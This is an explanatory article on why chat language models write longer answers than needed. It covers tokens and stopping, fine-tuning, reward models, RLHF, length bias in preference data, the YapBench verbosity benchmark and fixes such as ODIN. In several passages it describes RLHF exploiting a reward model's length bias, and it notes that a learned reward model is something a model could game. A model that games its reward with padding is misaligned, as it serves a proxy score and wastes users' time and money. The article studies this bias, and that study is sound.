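# Why language models give long answers: response length, perceived trustworthiness and the cost of tokens

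## Tokens, preference training and the price of an answer

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. These models often write more than a question needs. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) asked several models to name the largest planet in the solar system. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023, wrote only "Jupiter", which is a complete answer. DeepSeek-v3.2 named Jupiter in a sentence, added four bullet points of correct but unrequested detail about its size, mass, composition and Great Red Spot, and then named Jupiter again in a closing sentence.

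Cases like this raise the question of which parts of a model's training and testing reward length, and whether developers want long answers, tolerate them or never intended them. They also raise the question of whether readers trust the long answer more than the single word, and whether they have good reason to. The long answer is more expensive, because every piece of text a model writes costs money. Answering these questions requires knowing how a model writes, how it stops, and what its developers reward during training.

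### How a model writes and how it stops

A token is the piece of text that a model reads or writes in one step. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define it as a word or part of a word. In English, most tokens correspond to words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token is roughly four characters and 100 tokens are about 75 words. Other languages tend to split into smaller pieces. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the German title of one of Einstein's 1905 papers has 12 words and 27 tokens. Capital letters and spaces also affect the split, and different models split the same text differently, so a token count always applies to a particular model.

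A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the tokens so far. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it picks "all", the model next gives "the" a probability of 0.77. An answer of 300 tokens takes about 300 of these rounds, so longer answers take more time and computing.

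This loop doesn't fix the length of the answer beforehand. The model's vocabulary contains a special end-of-sequence token, and the response is complete when the model generates that token, as *Large Language Models* (2026) sets out formally. The model can therefore end the answer at any step. After "Jupiter" and a full stop, it assigns some probability to the end token and some to a new line that starts a list of facts. A terse model and a wordy one may encode the same facts about astronomy and differ mainly in how they split the probability at that point.

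OpenAI also lets developers stop a model's output by setting a maximum number of tokens or choosing a string of characters that ends it. A maximum cuts the text off at the limit, even mid-sentence, and doesn't make the answer more compact.

The length of an answer seems to be partly decided very early. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), a study of how fragile helpful answers are, tested whether a simple regression could predict the length of a response from the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In the three open models studied, the prediction worked best from layers about halfway through the network. The study also ran prompts with and without an added constraint on the answer and compared the next-token probabilities at each position. The probabilities diverged within the first three to five tokens. When asked to explain gradient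 descent, a method for training neural networks, an unconstrained Llama model opened with a bold heading, while the constrained version opened with an ordinary sentence. Opening with a heading commits the model to a structured document, which is rarely one line long.

### Pretraining and example answers

Developers train a chat model in stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 405B on more than 15 trillion tokens. Jurafsky and Martin explain that pretraining alone can produce answers to questions because the web is full of lists of questions followed by their answers. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely next word, and "Darwin" is likely to come after it.

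A model at this stage, usually called a base model, is still an unreliable assistant, because documents don't always follow a question with an answer. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe, which a base model may treat as the first item in a list and follow with a request for a cake recipe.

Supervised fine-tuning deals with this by training the model on example answers. Each example contains a marker that opens the user's turn, the instruction, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the response, and then the end token. Training raises the probability of the response and its end token given the instruction, so the model learns where answers stop as well as what they contain. If the people or models that wrote the examples usually finished with a summary, the model will learn to put the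 end token after a summary. Hewitt and colleagues used 1,030 examples, while Jurafsky and Martin write of hundreds of thousands.

To test how much of an assistant's behaviour depends on stopping properly, Hewitt and colleagues left a base model, Llama-2-7B, unchanged and combined its probabilities with those of a tiny hand-written program. The program slowly raised the probability of the end token as the response went on, penalised repetition, and shifted the probabilities of 15 particular words by a fixed amount. Another language model then compared the answers with those of a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, using a scoring method that corrects for length. The base model won 2.4% of these comparisons on its own and 24.4% with the three rules. The improvement reflects all three rules together, so it does not isolate the effect of the end token, but it suggests that small changes like these make up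 a good part of the difference between a base model and an assistant.

### Preference data and the reward model

Fine-tuning on examples gives the model one answer per question to imitate, but it doesn't show which of two decent answers people prefer. To learn this, developers collect preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a rater chose.

The "rater" is not always a person reading carefully. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used three public datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. Another dataset took technical questions from Stack Exchange and treated the answer with more upvotes as the preferred one. The third contained no human choices. A model wrote both answers, and the one written with an added instruction, such as to be unhelpful, counted as the worse answer.

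Developers then use the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, long before anyone applied it to chatbots. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

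P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand form shows that only the difference between the two rewards matters. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", and the reward model gives answer A, "Canberra", a reward of 2.0 and answer B, "Sydney", a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a rater will choose "Canberra" is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%. Rewards of 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 82%, and equal rewards would give 50%.

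Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If the rater picked "Canberra", the adjustment slightly widens the gap between the two answers' rewards; if the rater picked "Sydney", it narrows the gap by a larger step, because the prediction was further off. The data records which answer the rater chose but not why, so any feature that chosen answers tend to share can raise the reward. That feature may be accuracy, a polite tone or, since raters tend to favour longer answers, length.

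### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In the next stage, the chat model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure, from preference data onwards, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the ideas behind RLHF to economics, philosophy and optimal control as well as computer science.

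Left to itself, the algorithm would chase the reward model's score wherever it led, including into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty. In the version that Singhal and colleagues used, the algorithm maximises

r(x, y) − λ × KL

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it had after fine-tuning, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They used a λ of 0.04 for their standard runs. A larger λ keeps the model closer to its earlier habits, good and bad.

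In preference training, the score belongs to the answer as a whole. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, a set of course slides, says that preference training changes whole completions, while fine-tuning often leads the model to repeat particular sequences of tokens. A one-sentence answer and a six-paragraph answer each get one number. If the six-paragraph answer scores higher, the algorithm makes the end token less likely after the first sentence, without any instruction from a developer to write at length.

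### Checkable tasks and reasoning tokens

Developers can train a model on some tasks without the reward model. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a compiler, a unit test or a mathematics program checks the answer. Its example is nanochat, a small open-source chat model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, which can be trained this way on a set of grade-school word problems. In one of these problems, which Hewitt and colleagues also print, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The model writes out a solution, and a program extracts the final number and gives the reward if it is 72.

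Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why* that fine-tuning on examples teaches form, preference training teaches taste, and training on checkable tasks teaches judgment. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that replacing the learned reward model with a check removes a component that a model could game. The same paper notes that the check reports only success or failure at the end, not where a failed attempt went wrong. The check doesn't detect wasted tokens either, and in its simplest form it gives the same reward for a correct answer of 72 after 40 tokens of working as after 400.

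This kind of training helped to produce models that work through a problem at length before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it on a large scale for its R1 model, which wrote long chains of intermediate steps and went back over its own work. The tokens a model generates while working towards an answer are called reasoning tokens. Providers often hide them or show only a summary. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, *Reasoning models*, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem. In the guide's sample record of one request, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning tokens, and the other 162, or about 14%, made up the visible answer.

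When a model's reasoning is hidden, the length of its answer doesn't show how much it wrote. In an example from the same guide, a model answers a request for the capital of France in six words. The summary of its reasoning is more than seventy words long. In it, the model considers adding "just a hint of that charm" for which Paris is known, then settles on a direct reply. In the forum thread *Discrepancy in Token Counts*, a user of an older OpenAI model reported asking for the words "hello world" and counting four tokens in the reply. OpenAI's usage record showed 214 output tokens, 192 of them reasoning.

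A reasoning model has to stop twice, once at the end of its reasoning and again at the end of its answer. Developers can cap the length of both, and OpenAI also offers an effort setting that steers how much a model reasons. *Settle* (2026) compares capping the reasoning, which shortens it without changing the model, with training the model to write the marker that ends its reasoning. In this sense, stopping is a learned skill, and a model that is very good at mathematics can still be bad at it.

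### Charging by the token and by subscription

Providers commonly charge per token or by flat subscription. Developers who call a model from their own software usually pay a fixed price for each input token (the text sent to the model) and each output token (the text the model generates). OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output tokens, although the customer cannot read them. People who use a chat app often pay a flat monthly fee, which stays the same however long the answers are, normally within some limit on use, so the provider bears the cost of computing any extra text. The padded answer about Jupiter therefore brings in more revenue than a short one when a developer paying per token requests it, but only adds to the provider's costs when a subscriber does.

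## What counts as a verbose answer and how verbose models are

The Jupiter answer is easy to call padded because one word answers the question. Most requests are less simple, so judging whether an answer is too long requires a standard for how long it needed to be. Borisov and colleagues compare each answer with a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest one that is still correct, clear and enough for the request. Verbosity is any text beyond that.

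The length of an answer therefore doesn't determine whether it is verbose. Most of a 20-word reply to "Who wrote 1984?" is unnecessary, since "George Orwell" is enough, but a 900-word essay may not be verbose at all if the user wanted one that long.

### Thoroughness, repetition, hedging, formatting and reasoning

A thorough answer covers a lot of relevant content, but a longer answer doesn't always cover more. Leavitt, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, had several models describe images and used another model to split each description into separate factual claims. Qwen3.5-4B's descriptions averaged 5,229 characters and 18 claims, while InternVL3.5-4B's averaged 752 characters and 13.3 claims. Qwen's descriptions were about seven times as long but made only about a third more claims. Some of the extra text was the model's planning, such as a numbered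 step for identifying the main subject.

Repetition is usually verbose. One of Borisov and colleagues' prompts asks for the command in Git, a program that tracks changes to files, that uses the -A flag to stage all changes, "including modifications, additions, and deletions". The answer is `git add -A`. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus restated the request, gave the command in two forms, and then listed the three kinds of change the user had named. It also warned that the command would stage everything, which the user had asked for. The bullet points about Jupiter were also unnecessary, although they mostly didn't repeat anything.

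Hedging is harder to judge. A caveat belongs in the minimal answer if the answer would be wrong or misleading without it. When asked for the largest desert in the world, Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica and explained that a desert is a place with little rain or snow, whether hot or cold. Many readers expect the Sahara, so without the explanation they might think the correct answer was a mistake. The model then ranked the three largest deserts, which the user hadn't asked for. Models also sometimes add words when they are uncertain, so a caveat doesn't always reflect a real complication in the subject.

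Formatting can make an answer both longer and easier to read. Headings help readers find one part of a long guide, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 put a heading above a one-line Git command, which added length without making the answer easier to navigate.

Reasoning tokens should be counted separately from the answer because the reader often never sees them. When the whole prompt was "1", the open model Olmo-3.1-32B-Think wrote about 500 words of reasoning and then replied, "How can I help you? Ask me anything!" The reasoning was wasteful, but the reader still got a reply about as short as it could be.

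That kind of waste is hard to measure. According to Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, developers of most recent closed models hide the raw reasoning so that competitors can't train on it, so Nous Research counts billed output tokens instead. That count includes both the reasoning and the answer, so long reasoning and a padded answer can produce the same total. Leavitt, Joshi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kaiser and colleagues that tried to isolate the waste in 25 models, using artificial puzzles of adjustable difficulty. The share of tokens beyond what the answer needed varied about ninefold between models.

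### Three hard cases

The definition depends on what is "enough", which depends on who is asking. A programmer who asks how to count the lines in a file needs only the command, `wc -l file.txt`. A beginner may not know that `-l` makes the program count lines, or why the result shows a number followed by the name of the file, so a sentence of explanation that would be verbose for the programmer is part of a sufficient answer for the beginner.

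Borisov and colleagues ask what would be enough for "a typical user". The wording of a request can also indicate how much explanation the user needs. One of their prompts asks for the lines to be counted "using wc", which suggests that the user already knows the program. Without such a clue, there is a reasonable case for leaving the explanation out, because a beginner can ask for it in a few words, while an expert can't avoid reading it if it's included. The case is weaker when beginners don't know what to ask, and it fails when the command could delete their files.

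"Who discovered penicillin?" looks simpler, and the usual answer is Alexander Fleming. DeepSeek-v3.2 complimented the question, named Fleming in its second sentence, and went on for more than 300 words. Much of the rest was about Howard Florey and Ernst Chain, who led the work at Oxford that turned penicillin into a usable drug and shared the 1945 Nobel Prize with Fleming. Fleming's name alone would mislead a reader who wants to know whom to thank for the drug, but adding a clause about Florey and Chain would fix that in an answer of around 15 words. People can disagree about whether the minimal answer should include that clause and still agree that more than nine-tenths of DeepSeek's reply was excess.

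The prompt "42" contains no clear request. Gemini 3 Flash responded with about 250 words on the number's place in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, chemistry, rainbows, baseball and a Spider-Man film. Borisov and colleagues treat a short request for clarification as the minimal answer. This seems right when the user could mean almost anything, since a wrong guess wastes the whole reply. But many people who type only "42" probably have the novel in mind, and a bare "Please rephrase" would make them write again. GPT-5.2 mentioned the novel in one sentence and asked for context in the next. That reply is verbose by the strict definition, although it may well save some users a turn.

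### How YapBench measures excess text

Borisov and colleagues built these ideas into YapBench, a benchmark they published in January 2026. It contains 304 English prompts in three categories:

- 60 empty or ambiguous inputs, such as "fix this", "thanks" or a row of dots
- 126 factual questions with short, stable answers
- 118 requests for a single line of code or a single command

Each prompt comes with a baseline, which Borisov and colleagues judged to be the minimal sufficient answer. Their rule was that removing any token from the baseline should make it wrong or unclear. They shortened the baselines in internal review, and rewrote or dropped prompts on which reviewers kept disagreeing.

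If L is the length of a model's answer in characters and B is the length of the baseline, the score for one prompt is

YapScore = max(0, L − B)

Characters, unlike tokens, are the same unit for every model. The count excludes formatting symbols, such as the asterisks around bold text, but includes the words in a heading.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is the freezing point of water in Celsius and the baseline is "0", which is one character long. A wordier answer gives the temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, mentions standard atmospheric pressure, and says that impurities can change the freezing point. It is 147 characters long, so its score is 147 − 1 = 146. An answer shorter than the baseline scores zero rather than a negative number.

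Borisov and colleagues calculate a model's overall score, the YapIndex, by taking the median of its prompt scores in each category and averaging the three medians. GPT-5.2 had medians of 190 for ambiguous inputs, 49.5 for factual questions and 21 for code, so its YapIndex is (190 + 49.5 + 21) / 3, or 86.8. Each category counts for a third of the index, however many prompts it has. A companion measure multiplies the excess tokens by each model's price.

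Medians keep a few very long answers from dominating the result, but can also hide them. A model that matched the baseline on 60% of the factual questions and wrote essays for the other 40% would have a factual score of zero.

### Results for 76 model settings

The published ranking has 76 entries covering 62 models, 14 of which appear twice, once with reasoning switched on and once with it off. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer releases have since replaced that generation. Borisov and colleagues maintain an online leaderboard for later models.

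The table gives the median number of excess characters for some of the entries, all with reasoning off or at the default setting.

| Model | Ambiguous inputs | Factual questions | One-line code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226.0 |
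| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 539.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427.0 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least verbose model, and GLM-4.5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, was the most. The median was about 274 excess characters. That is nearly 70 tokens by OpenAI's rule of thumb of four characters to a token, or around 50 words, added to an answer that often needed only one or two words.

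Some models with neighbouring ranks have scores too close to tell apart. Borisov and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling their prompts and recalculating the scores. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were ten characters apart, but the 95% margins were about 17 characters either way for GPT-5.2 and 29 for Claude Opus 4.5. Both models differ from GLM-4.5 by far more than this uncertainty can explain, even though GLM-4.5's own margin was 487 characters.

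A model can be terse with one kind of prompt and wordy with another. GPT-5 had the lowest score on factual questions, with a median excess of 8.5 characters, but its median excess on ambiguous inputs was 272.5. GPT-4o had a median excess of 57.5 characters on ambiguous inputs and 395.5 on code. A single average hides these differences, so a developer choosing a model to write shell commands would do better to look at the code scores alone.

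Turning on reasoning usually made little difference to how verbose the visible answer was. In nine of the 14 pairs, the overall scores with and without reasoning were within ten characters of each other. Among the exceptions, DeepSeek-v3.2's score fell from 426.2 to 215 with reasoning on, while Qwen-Plus's rose from 267.3 to 800.3.

Newer models were slightly more verbose on average, but the evidence that models are becoming wordier is weak. Borisov and colleagues had release dates for 57 models and found a correlation of r = 0.21 between release date and YapIndex, so a straight-line trend over time accounts for only about 4% of the variation in YapIndex between models. If there were no trend, a sample of 57 independent models would still show a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 12% of the time.

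Zhipu AI's models, by contrast, became much less verbose. GLM-4.5 scored 1,427, GLM-4.6 scored 930.7 and GLM-4.7 scored 66.3, the fourth-lowest score in the ranking. A company can evidently remove most of the excess within a few versions. Borisov and colleagues also attribute such differences mainly to training after pretraining and to default style, though their benchmark measures only outputs and doesn't test the cause.

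### What the scores leave out

YapBench contains only prompts for which a short answer is right, so it can't measure verbosity in an essay, a lesson or medical advice. It also doesn't penalise a model for being too brief when detail would help. Borisov and colleagues plan to add prompts that call for detail to check for this.

YapBench also doesn't check whether answers are correct, on the grounds that almost any chat model can answer its questions. One prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the wrong answer "Sydney" would get the best possible score, zero, because it is shorter than "Canberra". The score also counts the characters in any extra text without accounting for factual errors in it. For example, when asked for the smallest planet, Grok-4.1-fast correctly named Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 kilometres, but then incorrectly added that Pluto, at 2,377 kilometres, is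 larger in diameter.

The baselines are another weak point because they reflect the benchmark developers' own judgment of what is enough. The paper uses two baselines for the freezing point of water, "0°C" in one place and "0" in another. If the baselines for factual questions had been 50 characters longer, enough for a short sentence, GPT-5.2's median of 49.5 would have fallen to about zero, while GLM-4.5's would still have been above 900. The order of the concise models therefore depends heavily on the choice of baseline, but their distance from the wordiest models doesn't.

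The test conditions also differ from everyday use. Borisov and colleagues sent each prompt with no earlier conversation to show what the user knew or wanted, and with no system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Chat apps normally have a system prompt, which can include instructions to give short or friendly answers. At least one model may have received one anyway, because Olmo's reasoning about the prompt "1" mentions instructions that gave its name and told it to be helpful. All the prompts are in English, so the scores may not carry over to other languages.

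### Growth in the length of answers

YapBench leaves out reasoning tokens whenever a provider reports them separately, so a model could write far more than before without any change in its score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, instead counted all the tokens models produced per question on three difficult tests: GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and two sets of competition mathematics problems. Leavitt, Joshi and colleagues cite Epoch's 2025 estimates that output grew about 2.2-fold a year for models without reasoning and about 5-fold a year for reasoning models. They add that reasoning models used about eight times as many tokens as the others.

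On GPQA Diamond, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 216 tokens per question, while GPT-4.1, from April 2025, averaged 797. That is 3.7 times as many, or roughly a doubling each year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 591 tokens without reasoning and 13,013 with a large reasoning allowance.

The growth rate for reasoning models is less certain than the other rate, partly because the reasoning models in Epoch's data came out over only seven months, from September 2024 to April 2025. Growth of 5 times a year amounts to about 2.6 times over seven months, and the yearly figure assumes that the same pace would continue. Epoch also ran many of these models at high reasoning settings, so their token counts partly reflect that choice.

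Neither rate measures how much of the text was unnecessary. Epoch AI's title limits the finding to "responses to benchmark questions", where working through the problem can improve the answer. GPT-4 got 31% of the GPQA questions right and GPT-4.1 got 67%. Some of the extra tokens may have contributed to that improvement and others may have been padding. Separating them would require the shortest sufficient answer to each question, including the working a particular model needs to get it right, and Epoch's data doesn't include such answers.

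On GPQA Diamond, Meta's small Llama 3-8B model averaged 379 tokens per answer and Llama 3.1-8B averaged 1,043. Both got 26% right, about what guessing would achieve on questions with four options, so the extra text seems to have been wasted on that test. On the harder of the standard mathematics problems, the newer model's answers were again about three times as long, but it got 23% right, compared with 6% for the older model. The two models were also trained differently, so this improvement can't be attributed to length alone.

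## How human ratings and reward models favour longer answers

RLHF makes answers longer. Raters choose the longer of two answers somewhat more often than the shorter one. The reward model trained on their choices learns to score longer answers higher, even when they are no better, and reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to write longer answers.

### From a slight lean to a long answer

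Preference data lean modestly towards longer answers. Singhal and colleagues found that the chosen answer was the longer one in 55.7% of pairs in the WebGPT dataset. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports 58% for a set of conversations from Anthropic. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports 66% for OpenAssistant, a collection of answers written and ranked by people.

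An invented example shows how a lean like this can produce long answers. Suppose a reward model has learned to give each answer a score equal to its quality plus 0.004 for every token. Someone asks why bread rises. Answer A explains it in 100 tokens and has a quality of 1.0. Answer B takes 200 tokens because it wanders into the history of baking, and it has a quality of 0.7. The rewards are

A: 1.0 + 0.004 × 100 = 1.4

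B: 0.7 + 0.004 × 200 = 1.5

The worse answer scores 0.1 higher, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a rater will prefer it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.1)), or about 52.5%.

That predicts one rater's choice hardly better than a coin toss. It matters because reinforcement learning uses the scores, and B scores higher every time. The algorithm makes answers like B more likely. The chat model then produces some even longer answers, which score higher still. At this rate, 75 extra tokens make up for a loss of 0.3 in quality.

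The rate of 0.004 per token is realistic. When Singhal and colleagues trained a model on WebGPT, its average answer grew by 130 tokens and its average reward rose by 0.70, or about 0.005 per token if length accounts for the whole rise. The rate varies with length, though. Zhao and colleagues fitted a curve of reward against length that was close to a straight line for short answers and flatter for medium ones, while long answers showed no steady pattern. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a paper on the effects of correcting a single bias, cites roughly 100 tokens as the point where the curve flattens. Padding a one-line answer into a paragraph therefore gains more reward than padding an essay by the same amount.

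Real reward models make mistakes that fit this account. Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on OpenAssistant. It predicted the rater's choice correctly in 86.8% of the pairs where the rater had chosen the longer answer, but in only 39.3% where the rater had chosen the shorter one, which is worse than guessing. The gap in Zhao and colleagues' test was smaller, at 80% and 59%. Despite this weakness, both reward models were right about 70% of the time overall, because the longer answer had won most of the test pairs.

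### Why raters choose longer answers

In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why chat models were more verbose than some people want. Schulman, who had led the creation of ChatGPT, thought biases in the ratings might be partly responsible. He pointed out that developers tend to train on one message at a time, not on a whole conversation. A rater who sees only one message will tend to find an answer that covers every possibility more complete than a clarifying question or a short reply that invites a follow-up.

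Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg. One possible response is "Do you want it soft or hard?" Another gives times for soft, medium and hard eggs, adjusts them for size and altitude, and explains how to peel the egg. In a real conversation, the user would answer the question and get a reply of a few words, which would satisfy many users. The rater never sees that reply, and has to choose between a response that contains cooking times and one that doesn't.

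Schulman offered this as a likely cause and cited no experiment. He also thought that part of the preference was real, since people often like bullet points and what he called "big info dumps". He suggested that speed might matter too, because people who have to wait for each word want the answer to get to the point, but may not mind skimming a long answer that arrives all at once. Raters who compare two finished answers presumably don't wait for either, so their ratings don't reflect the extra time a longer answer takes to generate.

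Chen and colleagues attribute the biases in preference data to the difficulty and subjectivity of rating, flawed rating criteria and the limited quality of some raters. Schulman also suspected that hired labellers sometimes paste the task into a chatbot and copy its answer, which would pass the chatbot's tendencies on to the model trained on those labels.

Human preference can't be the whole cause, however. Of the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, RLCD had the strongest bias towards length, with the longer answer labelled as better in 63.1% of pairs, even though no human raters chose between its answers. The answers labelled as worse in RLCD were made deliberately unhelpful, and such answers apparently tend to be shorter.

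The preference for longer answers seems to come from judgments of helpfulness, not from RLHF in general. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on ratings of how harmless answers were. Its scores fell slightly as answers got longer, with a correlation of about −0.3, and reinforcement learning with it didn't make answers longer. A refusal is usually both short and harmless, so a rater looking for harmlessness has less reason to choose the longer answer.

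### How much of RLHF's improvement was length

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the improvement from RLHF was due to longer answers. They started with fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B, a small model even then. For each of three datasets, they trained a reward model and used it for reinforcement learning.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
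| Average tokens before reinforcement learning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens afterwards | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Singhal and colleagues calculated the share of the gain that remained at equal length by sorting answers into ranges 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards within each range before and after training. On WebGPT the share was only 2%, so nearly all of the improvement came from longer answers. That figure is unreliable, because answers grew so much during training that few ranges contained many from both before and after. The researchers also trained a model with three times the usual penalty for departing from its original behaviour, which kept its answers shorter. The share rose to 15%, so length still accounted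 for most of the gain. The share on Stack may be higher partly because answers there were already close to the length limit before training and had little room to grow.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that took account of nothing but length:

reward = 1 − |tokens / target − 1|

The target for WebGPT was 156 tokens, so an answer of that length received the full reward of 1 and an answer of 78 tokens received 0.5, regardless of content. The model trained on this formula beat the original fine-tuned model in 56% of comparisons, and the model trained on the learned reward beat it in 58%. On the other two datasets, the length-only reward did slightly better than the learned one.

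These win rates come from simulated raters, language models that stand in for people and may favour length themselves. But length alone doesn't explain the win rates. When Singhal and colleagues took eight answers from the original WebGPT model and kept the longest, these averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. Answers from the model trained on the length formula were shorter, at 118 tokens, but won more often, so the training evidently changed something else about the writing. They suspect that the penalty for drifting ruled out repetitive filler, which meant the model had to become more descriptive to write more.

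Some of their sample answers are plainly padded. Before reinforcement learning, the WebGPT model answered in one sentence that adults don't roll out of bed because they have developed muscle memory that keeps them still. Afterwards, it wrote a long paragraph that added discomfort, safety concerns, medical conditions and medication, and concluded that staying in bed was mostly "a matter of choice and comfort".

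Much of the added length had little effect on the simulated raters' preferences. One adjustment, which rescaled the rewards during training, reduced the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 128. The shorter answers still won 49% of comparisons with the longer ones. Other remedies worked less well. Subtracting a penalty for length stopped the training from improving the reward on WebGPT and Stack, and on RLCD it produced shorter answers that won only 44% of comparisons with those from ordinary RLHF.

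Singhal and colleagues concluded that the reward model was the main source of the problem, so they also tried to correct its training data. They removed pairs of answers until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at each difference in length. On WebGPT, this eliminated the link between length and reward, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Always picking the longer answer would have been right 55.7% of the time, so the original reward model was only about six points more accurate than that rule.

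Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' predictions during training and found that on most pairs the models barely distinguished between the two answers. The confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, including most of the confident mistakes. A reward model that fails to learn why raters preferred one answer can still detect length easily, so even a weak preference for longer answers in the data can dominate its scores. This may explain why WebGPT's results depended most on length even though its data favoured longer answers the least.

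Balanced data worked much better on Stack. The resulting chat model gave answers averaging 148 tokens, fewer than before reinforcement learning, and its answers won 57% of comparisons with answers from ordinary RLHF. Technical questions may give a reward model more to learn from, such as whether an answer contains working code. On RLCD, balancing hardly weakened the link between length and reward.

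### The case for longer answers

Raters may be right to prefer longer answers. An extra paragraph can contain a reason, an example or a warning, and a reward model that ignored these would measure helpfulness poorly. In one sample from Singhal and colleagues, the WebGPT model was asked which of four mixtures a magnet could separate. Before reinforcement learning, it wrote only "paper cups and plastic cups", which is wrong. Afterwards, it correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails and explained its choice at length.

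*Reward Bias Substitution* accepts part of this argument. It cites research by Hu and colleagues in which reward rose with length when the extra tokens carried real information. It concludes that some of the correlation between length and reward can't be removed because it reflects how informative the answers are.

The best length for an answer also depends on the question. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, contrast requests that begin "Explain to me like I'm five", where people usually want a fuller answer, with a question such as what makes garlic spicy, where they want a direct one. They argue that a length correction that treats both the same will make the reward model less accurate, because it removes a preference that raters really had.

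The objection justifies only part of the preference. If longer answers won only because they contained more, a reward model that ignored length and judged content well should still favour the same answers, and training with it should make the chat model's answers just as long. Several groups have tested this by separating length from content.

### Taking length out of the reward

Chen and colleagues' method, ODIN, trains a reward model to predict raters' choices from the sum of two outputs. Training also pushes one output to track response length as closely as possible and the other to be uncorrelated with it. Developers then discard the length output and use the other, which is meant to represent quality, in reinforcement learning.

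The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.451 to −0.03, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Most of the reward model's ability to predict raters' choices therefore didn't depend on a simple link with length. Some of the imbalance remained, however, as the corrected model was right in 82.4% of pairs where the longer answer had won but only 45.4% of those where the shorter one had. This may be because longer answers were often better, or because the method didn't remove all of length's influence.

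To separate quality from length, Chen and colleagues chose chat models whose answers had similar average lengths, such as 230 or 260 tokens. Eight college students compared answers from models trained with ODIN against those from models trained with an ordinary reward and a length penalty. They preferred ODIN's answers at every length tested, by the widest margin at 260 tokens. The study was small, with 60 prompts in each group, and its guidelines told the students to value brevity. Still, the result suggests that training with a reward that does not rely on length produces better answers of similar length.

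Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, changed the training data instead. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers to a different length with the same meaning, or with a different meaning at about the same length. Suppose a reward model scores a 300-word answer above a 150-word one. If the ranking reverses when the long answer is cut to 150 words without losing any content, the original ranking depended on length. They labelled a pair of answers as biased if more than half of such rewrites reversed the ranking, which was true of 47% of their pairs.

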